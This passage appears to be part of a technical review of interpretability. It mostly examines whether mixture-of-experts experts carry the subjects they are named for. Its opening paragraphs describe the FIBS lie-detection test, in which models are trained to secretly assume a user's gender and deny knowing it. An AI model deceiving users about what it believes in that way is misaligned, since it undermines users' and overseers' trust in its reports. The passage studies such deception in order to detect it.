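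FIBS tests for knowing falsehoods, so it has to establish what a model believes but not whether it intends to deceive. Cooney and colleagues looked for beliefs in their models' written reasoning and in tasks that use the belief indirectly. For example, they asked a model trained to secretly assume the user is a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. It used the feminine form, "allée", although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On such tasks, their two sets of gender models used the trained assumption 60% and 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the models hold the belief and haven't only memorised a denial, but it doesn't prove that the belief is active during every denial.

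Cooney and colleagues also point out that this procedure is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Their selection favoured lies visible in the written reasoning, which partly explains why an AI judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Lies that leave no trace in a model's reasoning or other behaviour can't enter such a test, so its results give little evidence of how well a probe would detect them.

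## Mixture-of-experts models: experts given names after training

Unlike probes, most experts in a language model get their labels only after training. Engineers train the whole model to predict text, then check which tokens each expert processes. They may call an expert that processes a lot of programming text "the code expert". The word "expert" encourages such labels because human experts usually specialize in a subject, but ordinary training doesn't require a model's experts to do so.

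### How a router chooses experts

In a conventional language model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with a router and its experts. An early open model of this kind was Mixtral, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mixtral of Experts*. Its router multiplies the token's activations x by a matrix of trained weights W, which gives one score for each of the layer's eight experts. It keeps the two highest scores and ignores the rest:

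g = softmax(two highest scores in Wx)

output = sum of g_i × E_i(x) over the two selected experts

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights g are positive and add up to 1. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The other six experts don't run, which saves computation. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for any one token.

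Without a correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss. The version that Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give in *OpenMoE*, a report on another early open model, is

L = E × (m_1P_1 + m_2P_2 + … + m_EP_E)

where E is the number of experts, m_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the probability the router assigns to that expert, averaged over tokens. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If all four are equally busy, L is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router confidently sends every token to the same expert, L is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

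Neither the prediction loss nor the load-balancing loss rewards an expert for specializing in a subject. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that the prediction loss scores only the route a token took, and that load balancing depends only on overall totals. A layer that spreads medical text evenly over eight experts still balances its load. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) describes most experts as subdivisions of a larger network, made for efficiency.

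Experts may not specialize by subject unless training explicitly rewards it. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) found that routing stayed diffuse under the ordinary loss, with or without load balancing. Tasks matched experts clearly only when an additional loss rewarded sending each task to its own expert, and accuracy stayed about the same.

### Topics, tokens and word senses

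Jiang and colleagues tested whether experts in Mixtral specialised by subject by counting how often each one processed text from different sources. To their surprise, they found no obvious pattern by topic. In the first, middle and last layers, each expert processed very similar shares of the physics and mathematics papers, the biology abstracts and the philosophy papers. The shares differed slightly only for a collection of artificially generated maths problems.

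Some surface features of the text affected which expert a token went to. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent code. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In the middle layer, the first-choice expert was the same for two consecutive tokens 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

Xue and colleagues found a stronger version of this in OpenMoE, where routing depended mainly on the identity of the token. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whichever word it ended. The tokens most often routed to one expert included "can", "will" and "would", and those routed to another included "have", "has" and "had". The router favoured expert 21 for most code and maths, so an observer could easily have named it the code expert. But its most frequent tokens were "=", "and" and the line break, which are common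 in code and maths. An observer using that label would have correctly predicted much of the expert's traffic in programming files but misunderstood the reason for it, as with the "red" detector that responded to circles.

The experts specialised somewhat by language. For example, text in both simplified and traditional Chinese tended to go to experts 5 and 16. However, different languages mostly use different tokens, so routing by token identity would produce this pattern too.

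Antoine and colleagues tested six models and found that a token's route through the layers predicts its part of speech with 75% to 89% accuracy. Guessing each word's most common part of speech is 91% accurate, so this result doesn't show that routing depends on grammar beyond the identity of the word.

Later studies contradict the claim that context hardly matters. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 1,000 pairs of sentences containing the same word, with the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. The two occurrences shared fewer experts when the meanings differed. This was true of two versions of Mixtral and, to a greater degree, of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 also has 256 experts per layer instead of eight and was trained differently, so it isn't clear that size explains the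 bigger effect.

These findings conflict, because both groups measured how context affects the routing of the same token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), who also found context-dependent routing, suggest in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that OpenMoE was trained too little. That may not fully explain the conflict, since Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE. Depth also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues placed "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a piece of code, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts in its first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. An expert's name may therefore describe the tokens most often routed to it reasonably well in an early layer but poorly in a later one.

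### Routing follows the geometry of the activations

Wang and colleagues argue that experts specialise only to the extent that the model's activations already separate different inputs. Their reasoning starts from the fact that the router just multiplies activations by a matrix. For two tokens with activations x and x′,

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two lists of activations and ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any distance. If the activations are close together, the router's scores must be close too, so the tokens will usually go to the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which activations vary most, and confirm the pattern in five models.

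The inequality works in only one direction, so tokens with identical router scores can have very different activations. For example, a router that uses only the first of two activations gives the tokens (1, 5) and (1, −5) the same scores, although they are far apart. Tokens that share an expert may therefore have little in common. Finding out what an expert's inputs share requires understanding the activations first, and then finding which differences between them do not affect the router's scores.

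Whether an expert has a recognisable subject then depends on whether the model represents texts on that subject similarly. Models often do this for broad categories. Wang and colleagues found that maths texts and ordinary web pages differed in their activations and in the experts they used. The pattern did not hold for individual problems. The researchers took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition maths questions and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Two models' solutions to the same question shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to different questions. The writer's style evidently affected routing about as much as the mathematical content.

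In its deeper layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but the routing diverged once it began to write its answer. An engineer who named these experts from prompts alone would miss much of what they do.

Experts are still not interchangeable. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, studied the regions of activation space that experts receive in six models. Different experts' regions differed about as much as one expert's region varied internally, so the experts did not divide the space neatly between them. But the experts a router selected always fitted the token better than a set of alternatives that were used about as often. At the median, the alternatives left 28% more of the token's activations unexplained.

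### One expert, eleven kinds of meaning

If an expert doesn't have a single subject, it might have several unrelated ones. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this idea in *RouterInterp*, published in October, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, of which only a few may be active at once:

z = the largest s values of (A(x − b) + c), with all others set to zero

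rebuilt x = Dz + b

Training adjusts the matrices A and D and the constants b and c to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. For gpt-oss-20b, the list has 131,072 features, and 64 or 128 of them are active for a typical token. Because so few are active, each feature often corresponds to something a person can describe, such as the names of herbs.

For each expert, the researchers estimated how much each feature helped raise the expert's score above the level needed for selection. They took the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens sent to that expert, and used each feature for only one expert. A language model then described the features, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

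Lasy and colleagues reasoned that if an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. Twenty random features should fall into about 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters, because each feature has a 0.98 chance of missing any given cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller open model. One expert responded to both preprocessor directives in C code and herbs and spices. Another responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

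The prediction of one cluster is rather strict, because with 50 clusters a real medical expert could have features in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs. The result is still hard to reconcile with a single subject, particularly given pairs like C directives and spices. But 11 is well below 16.6, so the features have more in common than a random selection would.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. Some experts strongly favoured one source, such as GitHub or scientific papers, but most received each source's tokens at close to the overall rate.

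There are two arguments for why training might produce such mixtures. The first is that an expert has limited capacity, so the computations it learns can interfere with one another when they run at the same time. Code directives and spices rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference, whereas two closely related medical topics would often be active at once. Training might therefore favor a router that sends unrelated inputs to the same expert.

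The second argument is about the load-balancing loss. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, this loss pushes the router to spread that text over all the experts. The analysis by Wang and colleagues shows how this could work. Each token's activations are a sum x = μ + ξ, where every token in the batch shares μ, and ξ varies between tokens. If Wμ gives expert 3 a high score, that pushes every token toward expert 3 and unbalances the load. The loss is lowest when Wμ gives all the experts the same score, so that μ has no effect on which ones are selected. In a medical batch, μ would include whatever marks the text as medical, so the router would learn to select experts without using that information.

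The derivation uses a simplified loss, but it fits an earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues cite. In that experiment, models lost their specialisation by topic when their developers balanced the load within small batches instead of large ones. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so the argument seems weaker there unless its developers balanced smaller portions separately. Lasy and colleagues did not train models to test either argument, and interference may well explain more of the result.

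### Experts named for an operation

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic about labels. They agree that few experts cover a broad subject such as biology, but argue that many perform a narrow task. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers, and another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine". This is compatible with the Mixtral result, since physics and philosophy papers can both contain LaTeX brackets.

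To label an expert, the researchers collected the 20 passages in which it contributed most to the model's activations. They measured contribution as the size of the expert's output multiplied by its router weight, because the router can select an expert that then does almost nothing. A language model summarised the passages in one sentence. A second language model received that sentence with ten passages in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts were active, and judged whether each passage fitted the sentence. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

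Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method with a harder test and got average scores of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. These scores are lower than in the original test partly because a smaller share of the passages were positive. Labelling every passage positive gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive, but 0.26 when 15% are, as in the harder test. The harder test also required a closer match between label and passage, and drew its positive passages from everything the expert processed, rather than only from passages where the expert's contribution was largest.

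The disagreement between the two groups is real, because both describe whole experts and both tested OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues conclude that one sentence can describe most experts. Under the harder test, such sentences did little better than always answering "yes", and they scored zero for 19% of OLMoE's experts. Longer descriptions built from 45 sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. A short label probably describes an expert's strongest activity quite well but leaves out most of the rest. The harder test is the relevant one for anyone using the label to predict when the expert will be active.

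Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts on word prediction. From each expert's label, they generated sentences in which the expert should help to predict a particular word, such as "room" after "We need to address the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer, or among the eight largest. 80% of the time, the router didn't select the expert on sentences written for other experts.

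These figures are less impressive than they look, because OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts for each token. Reaching the top eight means little more than that the router selected the expert, and a random expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time. The contrast between the two kinds of sentence is better evidence. It shows that the labels predict some of the cases in which an expert is active, but it doesn't rule out that the same expert has many other functions. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them by ablation.

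### Disabling sixteen experts at a time

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria did the most careful ablation of named experts so far in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (June 2026). They tested Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. In each layer, the router selects eight of 128 experts for each token, and another expert is always active.

The researchers recorded which experts processed different kinds of text. They then formed six families of 16 experts, one each for the experts most associated with Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, maths, code and general reasoning. They fixed the families, their labels and the rule for judging them before disabling anything, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. To disable a family, they set its router scores to minus infinity, so that other experts processed its tokens.

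A family passes if it meets two conditions. First, disabling it must harm the labelled ability by more than two standard deviations above the average harm from disabling 16 random experts, based on about ten random draws. Second, it must harm every other ability at most one third as much as the labelled one. The researchers compared languages only with languages and skills only with skills.

They measured harm as the increase in the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token). The table shows the results on text that was not used to choose the families.

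| Family | Rise on labelled ability (95% interval) | Limit from random experts | One third of the rise | Worst rise elsewhere | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass, by 0.002 | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
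| Maths | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 (maths) | fail, by 0.009 | fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | 0.03 | – | fail | fail |

A 1.80 rise in loss is large because it multiplies the model's perplexity by e^1.80, or about six, which took perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty. Loss on English text also rose, but by 0.43, well below the permitted 0.60.

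Spanish and code fall narrowly on opposite sides of the line. The stricter rule allows for this uncertainty by comparing the highest plausible harm elsewhere with one third of the lowest plausible harm to the labelled ability. For Arabic, one third of 1.73 is 0.58, which leaves room above 0.43. For Spanish, one third of 1.23 is 0.41, so Spanish fails even before allowing for error in the 0.43. Code fails in the same way, since one third of 0.39 is 0.13. Maths has a measured harm elsewhere of 0.08, below its limit of 0.11, but fails because the highest plausible value is above that limit.

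The rule may be slightly too strict for the Spanish experts. Disabling 16 random experts could raise the loss on Arabic by up to 0.64, so the rise of 0.43 from disabling the Spanish experts doesn't show that they have any special connection with Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic families share two experts, but Salomone and colleagues didn't test whether those two caused the rise.

Several verdicts changed with the measurement:

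- On a different collection of texts, the Spanish family passed clearly.
- The maths family looked selective when the researchers measured how probable the model found correct solutions. When they had the model solve problems instead, accuracy fell by 16 points on maths and by 11 points on general reasoning, far more than one third.
- Disabling the code family didn't change the number of programming problems solved. Yet it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29, and on maths problems by 0.62.

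The accuracy results come from small tests. The maths test had only 25 questions, so a 16-point difference is four questions, and the programming test had 60. The code result could mean that other experts can take over, or that the test was too small to detect the harm. Loss and the number of problems solved also test different claims. Experts could be called "code experts" because they process code or because the model needs them to write code, and only the first claim has good support here.

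The study also shows that a widely used expert isn't necessarily important. Disabling up to 32 of the experts used most widely across subjects reduced accuracy on general reasoning by only about 11 points. Salomone and colleagues repeated the main test on a version of the model stored at higher numerical precision. Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule, and Spanish now failed the original rule too.

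These findings all concern one model. To check their method, the researchers confirmed that it could find the separate language and task experts reported in another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but their figures for that model compare routing, not the effects of ablation. They had no example of a model known to lack such families of experts.

Even the label "Arabic" may be imprecise. The researchers suggest that a router can easily separate Arabic because it has its own script. If so, "experts on Arabic script" might describe the family better. Testing the family on Persian and Urdu, which use versions of the same script, would help to decide. Judging by the mixed experts in gpt-oss-20b, these experts could also do other work that none of the tests covered.

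### Subject-specific neurons in mixed experts

Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a subject can be well separated from others at the level of neurons even when no expert is devoted to it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026). They scored each neuron in six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight for its expert, and took the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind, such as medicine or code, shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. The overlap expected by chance is about 6%.

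On average, 13% to 23% of experts each contained an unusually large share of the neurons specific to a subject, and together these experts contained 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also sent them more text on that subject than on other subjects, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. But the same experts also contained neurons for other subjects and processed text on those subjects.

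This removes the apparent conflict between reports of subject preferences and reports of mixed experts. Suppose an expert has 40 neurons for medicine, 20 for law and 20 for code. It will receive more medical text than average, so researchers studying routing may call it a medical expert, while researchers studying what activates it will find three subjects. Both would be right about what they measured. The label "medicine" would fit the 40 neurons much better than it fits the whole expert. It may not fit even those neurons exactly, because task format also mattered: multiple-choice and free-form texts on similar content shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

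Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, found a similar result in a small, unusual model with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Each expert reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction, so it is closer to a single neuron than to one of Mixtral's experts. They inspected the experts and judged that about 15% had a single clear concept, such as European capitals, and 65% were still somewhat mixed.

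Disabling one "geographic" expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on suitable prompts, while disabling a random expert had no effect. Disabling the experts labelled for numbers and for linking words like "moreover" did almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Their labels did accurately describe what they would write. The experts selected for the word "bank" differed by 86% between a sentence about a river and one about finance, though this is a single example.

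Ablating neurons can have far more selective effects than ablating the Command A+ families did. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used 46 tasks from four domains, which were language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task and replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

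This is consistent with the results of Salomone and colleagues, who disabled whole experts and chose them by the text they received. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, which predicts the effect of an ablation much better. Han and colleagues also grouped maths and code together as formal reasoning. Under that label, the harm to maths from disabling the code family would have counted as evidence that the label was right.

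## Experts trained on a named subject

People can easily misname an expert when they label it after training. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a subject first and training the expert on text about it. The label then accurately describes the training data, but it may still mislead people about what the expert computes, because text on one subject can also teach skills that other subjects require.

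### A maths expert that can program

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, built a mixture-of-experts model from separately trained language models, in three steps:

1. Branch: they made three copies of Llama-2 7B, a conventional language model.
2. Train: they trained one copy on maths (201 billion tokens), one on code (210 billion) and one on Wikipedia (42 billion), each in isolation from the others.
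3. Mix: in each layer, they placed the feed-forward networks of the three copies and of the original model side by side as four experts. They averaged all the other parameters, including the attention weights, which control how each token draws on earlier ones. They then added a router that selects two experts per token and trained the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

Before the mixing step, each copy is a complete model, so the researchers could measure what it had learned from training on one subject. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

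| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (programming) | Natural Questions (facts) | TriviaQA (trivia) | MMLU (exams in many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7 | 12.8 | 16.4 | 58.5 | 46.1 |
| Maths copy | 39.5 | 25.0 | 14.4 | 37.1 | 52.0 |
| Code copy | 12.0 | 31.7 | 11.5 | 29.9 | 39.6 |
| Wikipedia copy | 11.7 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 57.2 | 43.1 |

The maths and code copies did best on their own subjects, so their labels fit in that sense. But training on maths also nearly doubled the programming score, a gain about two thirds as large as the one from training on code.

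Part of the reason is that the "maths" data contained code. About 3% of it came from GitHub, a site for sharing software, and 14% from AlgebraicStack, a collection of mathematical programs. The label was slightly inaccurate even as a description of the data. The benefit was also mostly one-way, since training on code lowered the score on school maths.

The maths copy also had the best score on MMLU, which the researchers attribute to the many mathematical subjects in that test. The Wikipedia copy did worse than the original model, though someone choosing an expert by name for a broad exam would probably have picked it.

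### When the router ignores the name

Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that the load-balancing loss strongly affected how well an expert's label predicted when the mixed model's router would use it. Without this loss, the router relied mainly on the maths expert for every kind of task and hardly ever selected the code expert, even for programming. With it, the router used the code expert most for both code and maths.

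After 10 billion tokens of joint training, load balancing had raised the HumanEval score from 19.5% to 27.4% and lowered the GSM8K score from 34.6% to 29.8%. On GSM8K, the router trained with load balancing mostly selected the code expert and the original model's expert, although the code copy alone had solved only 12.0% of these problems and the maths copy 39.5%. The router used the maths expert more on MATH, a set of harder problems.

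The researchers suggest that GSM8K has less in common with the maths expert's training data because it mainly requires common sense and simple arithmetic. That explanation fits poorly with the large difference between the two copies' scores. But joint training had already changed the experts, so the code expert may have learned some maths.

The model that hardly used its code expert still solved 19.5% of the programming problems, compared with 12.8% for the original Llama-2. Some of this ability may have come from the maths expert and some from the attention weights. The code copy contributed a quarter of the average that produced those weights, so training on code affected more of the model than the expert named "code".

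To test whether keeping the subjects apart matters, the researchers cut each of the four feed-forward networks into quarters and built new experts, each containing one quarter from every subject. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 34.7 to 22.2. Two of these blended experts together supply only half of each original network, which could explain the drop, so the result is weak evidence that subject boundaries matter. Disabling the original experts one at a time would better test whether their names describe what they compute.

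### Removing an expert and its data

In Branch-Train-MiX, joint training lets each expert learn from every subject. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training each expert separately, so that organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The organisation copies the model's feed-forward networks to make a second expert, then trains only that copy and its part of the router on 50 billion tokens of its own text. The attention weights and the public expert stay frozen.

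The router gives expert *i* a score r_i·x, where x is the token's activations and r_i is a list of weights belonging to that expert. r_i starts as the average of numerical summaries of documents on the expert's subject. Each organisation then trains its r_i against the public expert's fixed weights, r_pub. To combine the experts, the researchers put all these lists into one router.

The maths and code experts never compete during training, so one of them could score too highly when they meet in the combined model. To reduce this risk, the researchers add a negative constant b_i to each subject expert's score. The expert then beats the public one only if

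r_i·x + b_i > r_pub·x

The researchers can optionally tune the router afterwards on public text that resembles the private data.

With this design, the label reliably shows which data an expert was trained on. If a news publisher withdraws, developers can delete the news expert, and no remaining parameter will have learned from the publisher's articles. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, scores for writing news fell and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. In Command A+, Salomone and colleagues reliably found this kind of selective drop only for the Arabic experts.

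However, removing data doesn't necessarily remove an ability. The public model's training data excluded text a classifier had identified as news, yet the model scored 76.0 for news writing, as graded by another language model. An ordinary model trained further on news scored 77.7, so the ability to write news mostly came from other text.

The same problem could be more serious for code. Shi and colleagues trained ordinary models on single subjects and tested their programming, using 100 questions per test:

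| Model | Programming score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Trained further on maths | 18.1 | 50.4 |
| Trained further on code | 22.4 | 6.0 |
| FlexOlmo with public, maths, code and educational experts | 17.3 | 50.7 |

The maths model gained about 80% as much programming ability as the code model. FlexOlmo, which includes a code expert, programmed no better than the maths model. If the owner of the code withdrew it, developers could truthfully say that FlexOlmo no longer used that code, but it might still program nearly as well. Repeating the news experiment with the code expert would test this.

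In the version with eight experts, text on a subject tended to activate the matching expert, which supports the labels. The public expert was also often active, and the combination of experts varied between layers. Four experts process each token in every layer, so each token of a maths problem passes through at least three experts with other names.

### Language, logic, social and world

A label that names a mental ability is harder to check than one that names a kind of text. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) based the names of four experts on networks in the human brain. "Language" corresponds to regions that process words, "logic" to regions that become more active in demanding tasks, "social" to regions for reasoning about other people's thoughts, and "world" to a network involved in memory and in connecting events over time.

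The model, MiCRo, starts as a small conventional language model. The researchers copy each of its layers four times, including the attention weights, and add a router that sends each token to one of the copies. Training has three stages:

1. The researchers train the experts on 3,055 examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o assigns each sentence to one of the four experts, and that expert trains on the sentence's tokens.
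2. They freeze the experts and train the router on the same examples.
3. They train the whole model on about 939,000 general examples, without forcing the experts to keep their roles.

The experts' names depend on GPT-4o's judgements about the first 3,055 examples. The boundaries between subjects are also debatable. For example, the researchers chose physics problems to represent logic, but biology and chemistry problems to represent knowledge of the world.

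AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the finished experts as "interpretable and causally meaningful". Their ablation results support this description for the logic expert. Removing it substantially reduced performance on MATH and GSM8K, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. In the Llama-3.2-1B version, accuracy without the social expert rose from 34.7% to 39.0% on GSM8K and from 4.6% to 6.1% on MATH. GSM8K gives the better evidence, because the full model solves only 4.6% of the MATH problems and removing an expert can't lower that score by much.

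Human judgements support the social label. People had rated 1,000 six-word sentences for how much each concerned someone's mental state. These ratings correlated more strongly with the router's probability of choosing the social expert than with its probability of choosing any of the other three. In such short sentences, some of this correlation could come from the router responding to single words such as "believes".

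The human ratings are still more convincing than another test, in which the router usually sent questions written by GPT-5 to the intended expert. GPT-5 wrote the questions from the same descriptions of brain networks that GPT-4o had used to label the training sentences. The result shows that the router learned the distinctions in those descriptions, but both language models could have misapplied the label "social" in the same way.

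The researchers also tested MiCRo with localisers, a method neuroscientists use to find, for example, the brain's language regions by looking for areas that respond more to sentences than to made-up words. They compared MiCRo's activations on contrasting sets of texts and selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to one set relative to the other. The language localiser mostly selected units in the language expert, and the localiser for demanding tasks mostly selected units in the logic expert. The localiser for reasoning about other minds failed to identify the social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the small set of texts used for that test, which is plausible, but the social label still has less support than the other two.

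Removing the language expert harmed performance on every benchmark, and the early layers send most tokens to it whatever the subject. Damage to the human language network can leave general reasoning intact, but MiCRo receives every problem as text, so it would need the expert for arithmetic even if the expert handled only language. The ablations therefore can't show whether it handles only language or does general early processing for all tasks.

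The labels also depend on the model's architecture. The researchers repeated the training with ordinary mixture-of-experts models, in which the experts have separate feed-forward networks but share their attention weights:

| Size of original model | Did the experts specialise as intended? |
|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | partly |
| 360 million | partly |
| 1 billion | yes |
| 1.7 billion | no |
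| 3 billion | no |

The two smallest models often used the language expert regardless of the subject. Even the 3-billion-parameter model specialised when it had separate attention weights. The same curriculum can therefore produce an expert that fits the name "social" in one model but not in another. An engineer who named the experts from the training plan, without checking the finished model, would get some of the names wrong.

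There is further evidence from separate models that training on a named ability can have roughly the intended effect. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model for each of six domains, including social, numerical and spatial processing. On text from each domain, the matching model improved more than the other five, with average reductions in perplexity of 22% to 40%.

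The researchers then used each model's activations to predict brain scans of people listening to stories or reading. The models tended to have their largest relative advantage in the brain regions associated with their own domain. Control models, such as ones trained on pirate English, didn't show this pattern. This is evidence that the training changed the models' representations in the expected direction. It doesn't show that the social model changed only in social ways, because a model that improves most on social text can also improve on other text.

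Instructing an unchanged model to focus on a domain had a similar effect. The original models may therefore already have represented these domains, and training may have made those representations more prominent.

### Groups formed without subject labels

Designers could also let the model find its own subjects. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) argue that subject labels are ambiguous, expensive to obtain for a large dataset and likely to reflect human biases, and that fixed subjects make a model harder to apply to new ones. Their method uses only the boundaries between documents, assuming that a document is usually about one subject.

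For every document, the router calculates each expert's probability for each token, averages these probabilities over the document, and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages. It then selects each token's eight experts only from this pool. If *d* is 32, for example, every token in a recipe uses eight of the same 32 experts, while a legal contract may use a different 32. Training varies *d* at random between documents so that the model works with pools of different sizes.

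Balancing the load within small batches would work against this rule, so the researchers balance it over a much larger collection of documents. This keeps the experts used equally overall while still allowing a single document to use only some of them.

EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, one of which is always active. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it and a standard mixture-of-experts model on the same trillion tokens. With all their experts available, the two models scored about the same on MMLU (42.8% for EMO and 42.4% for the standard model), though EMO did slightly worse on several other benchmarks.

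The researchers then tested how well a small set of experts could handle one subject. For a subject such as biology, they ran a few example questions through the model, kept the experts with the highest average router probabilities and deleted the rest. The table shows the approximate loss of accuracy, averaged over subjects.

| Experts kept | EMO | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 point | 10 points |
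| 12.5% | 3 points | 15 points |

The standard model still performed poorly with few experts, even when they were chosen by a better method. Applying the document rule only during the last 50 billion tokens of training helped somewhat. Keeping 25% of that model's experts reduced its MMLU accuracy from 42.3% to 38.8%, while a model trained under the rule throughout dropped from 42.8% to 41.4%.

These results show that the chosen experts are nearly sufficient for a subject. They don't show that the experts compute only that subject, since the biology set might also answer history questions well. Two other results give some indirect evidence that the sets are specialised. As random sets of experts got smaller, they soon did no better than guessing, and on MMLU's miscellaneous "other" questions, EMO's small sets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Giving history questions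 to the biology set would directly test whether it is specialised.

The groups EMO learned are easier to recognise than the standard model's. When the researchers grouped tokens by which experts processed them, EMO's groups included "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections", while the standard model's included "prepositions" and "definite articles". But EMO also had groups for news reporting and for reviews of films and books, which are kinds of writing as much as subjects. A document usually has one author, format and style as well as one topic, so the training rule can favour groups based on any of these.

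After training, Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, named the groups, so these names need the same tests on new text as the names of experts in ordinary models.

Wang, Bhagia and Min say that fixed human categories limit a model's performance. Their experiments don't test this claim, because they compare EMO with standard models, which have no such categories. With four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across eight groups of benchmarks. This was higher than the 46.3 of a standard mixture-of-experts model given the same amount of computation, but lower than the 51.5 of one given the same amount of data, which required about twice the computation.

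The stronger argument against imposed categories is that the labels may not match the model's abilities. The programming scores suggest that a model uses some of the same skills for maths and code, which the people who collect the data treat as separate subjects. Two experts trained separately can each learn those shared skills, which neither label describes. EMO's rule lets maths and code documents share some experts and differ in others. This should bring the groups of experts closer to the model's own division of work, but people then have to find out what each group does.

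Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could disable groups of experts to restrict access to risky biomedical knowledge. That would work only if the remaining experts couldn't supply the same knowledge. The experiments that kept only a few experts didn't test this. Models trained on maths can also program, which is a good reason to check.

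## Gradient routing: parameters reserved for a labelled topic

FlexOlmo keeps subjects apart by training each expert separately. Gradient routing tries to keep them apart within a single training run. Engineers reserve some of a network's parameters for a topic and label the training examples, and a mask determines which parameters each example may change. If text labelled "biology" can change only the reserved parameters, deleting those parameters after training should remove what the model learned from that text.

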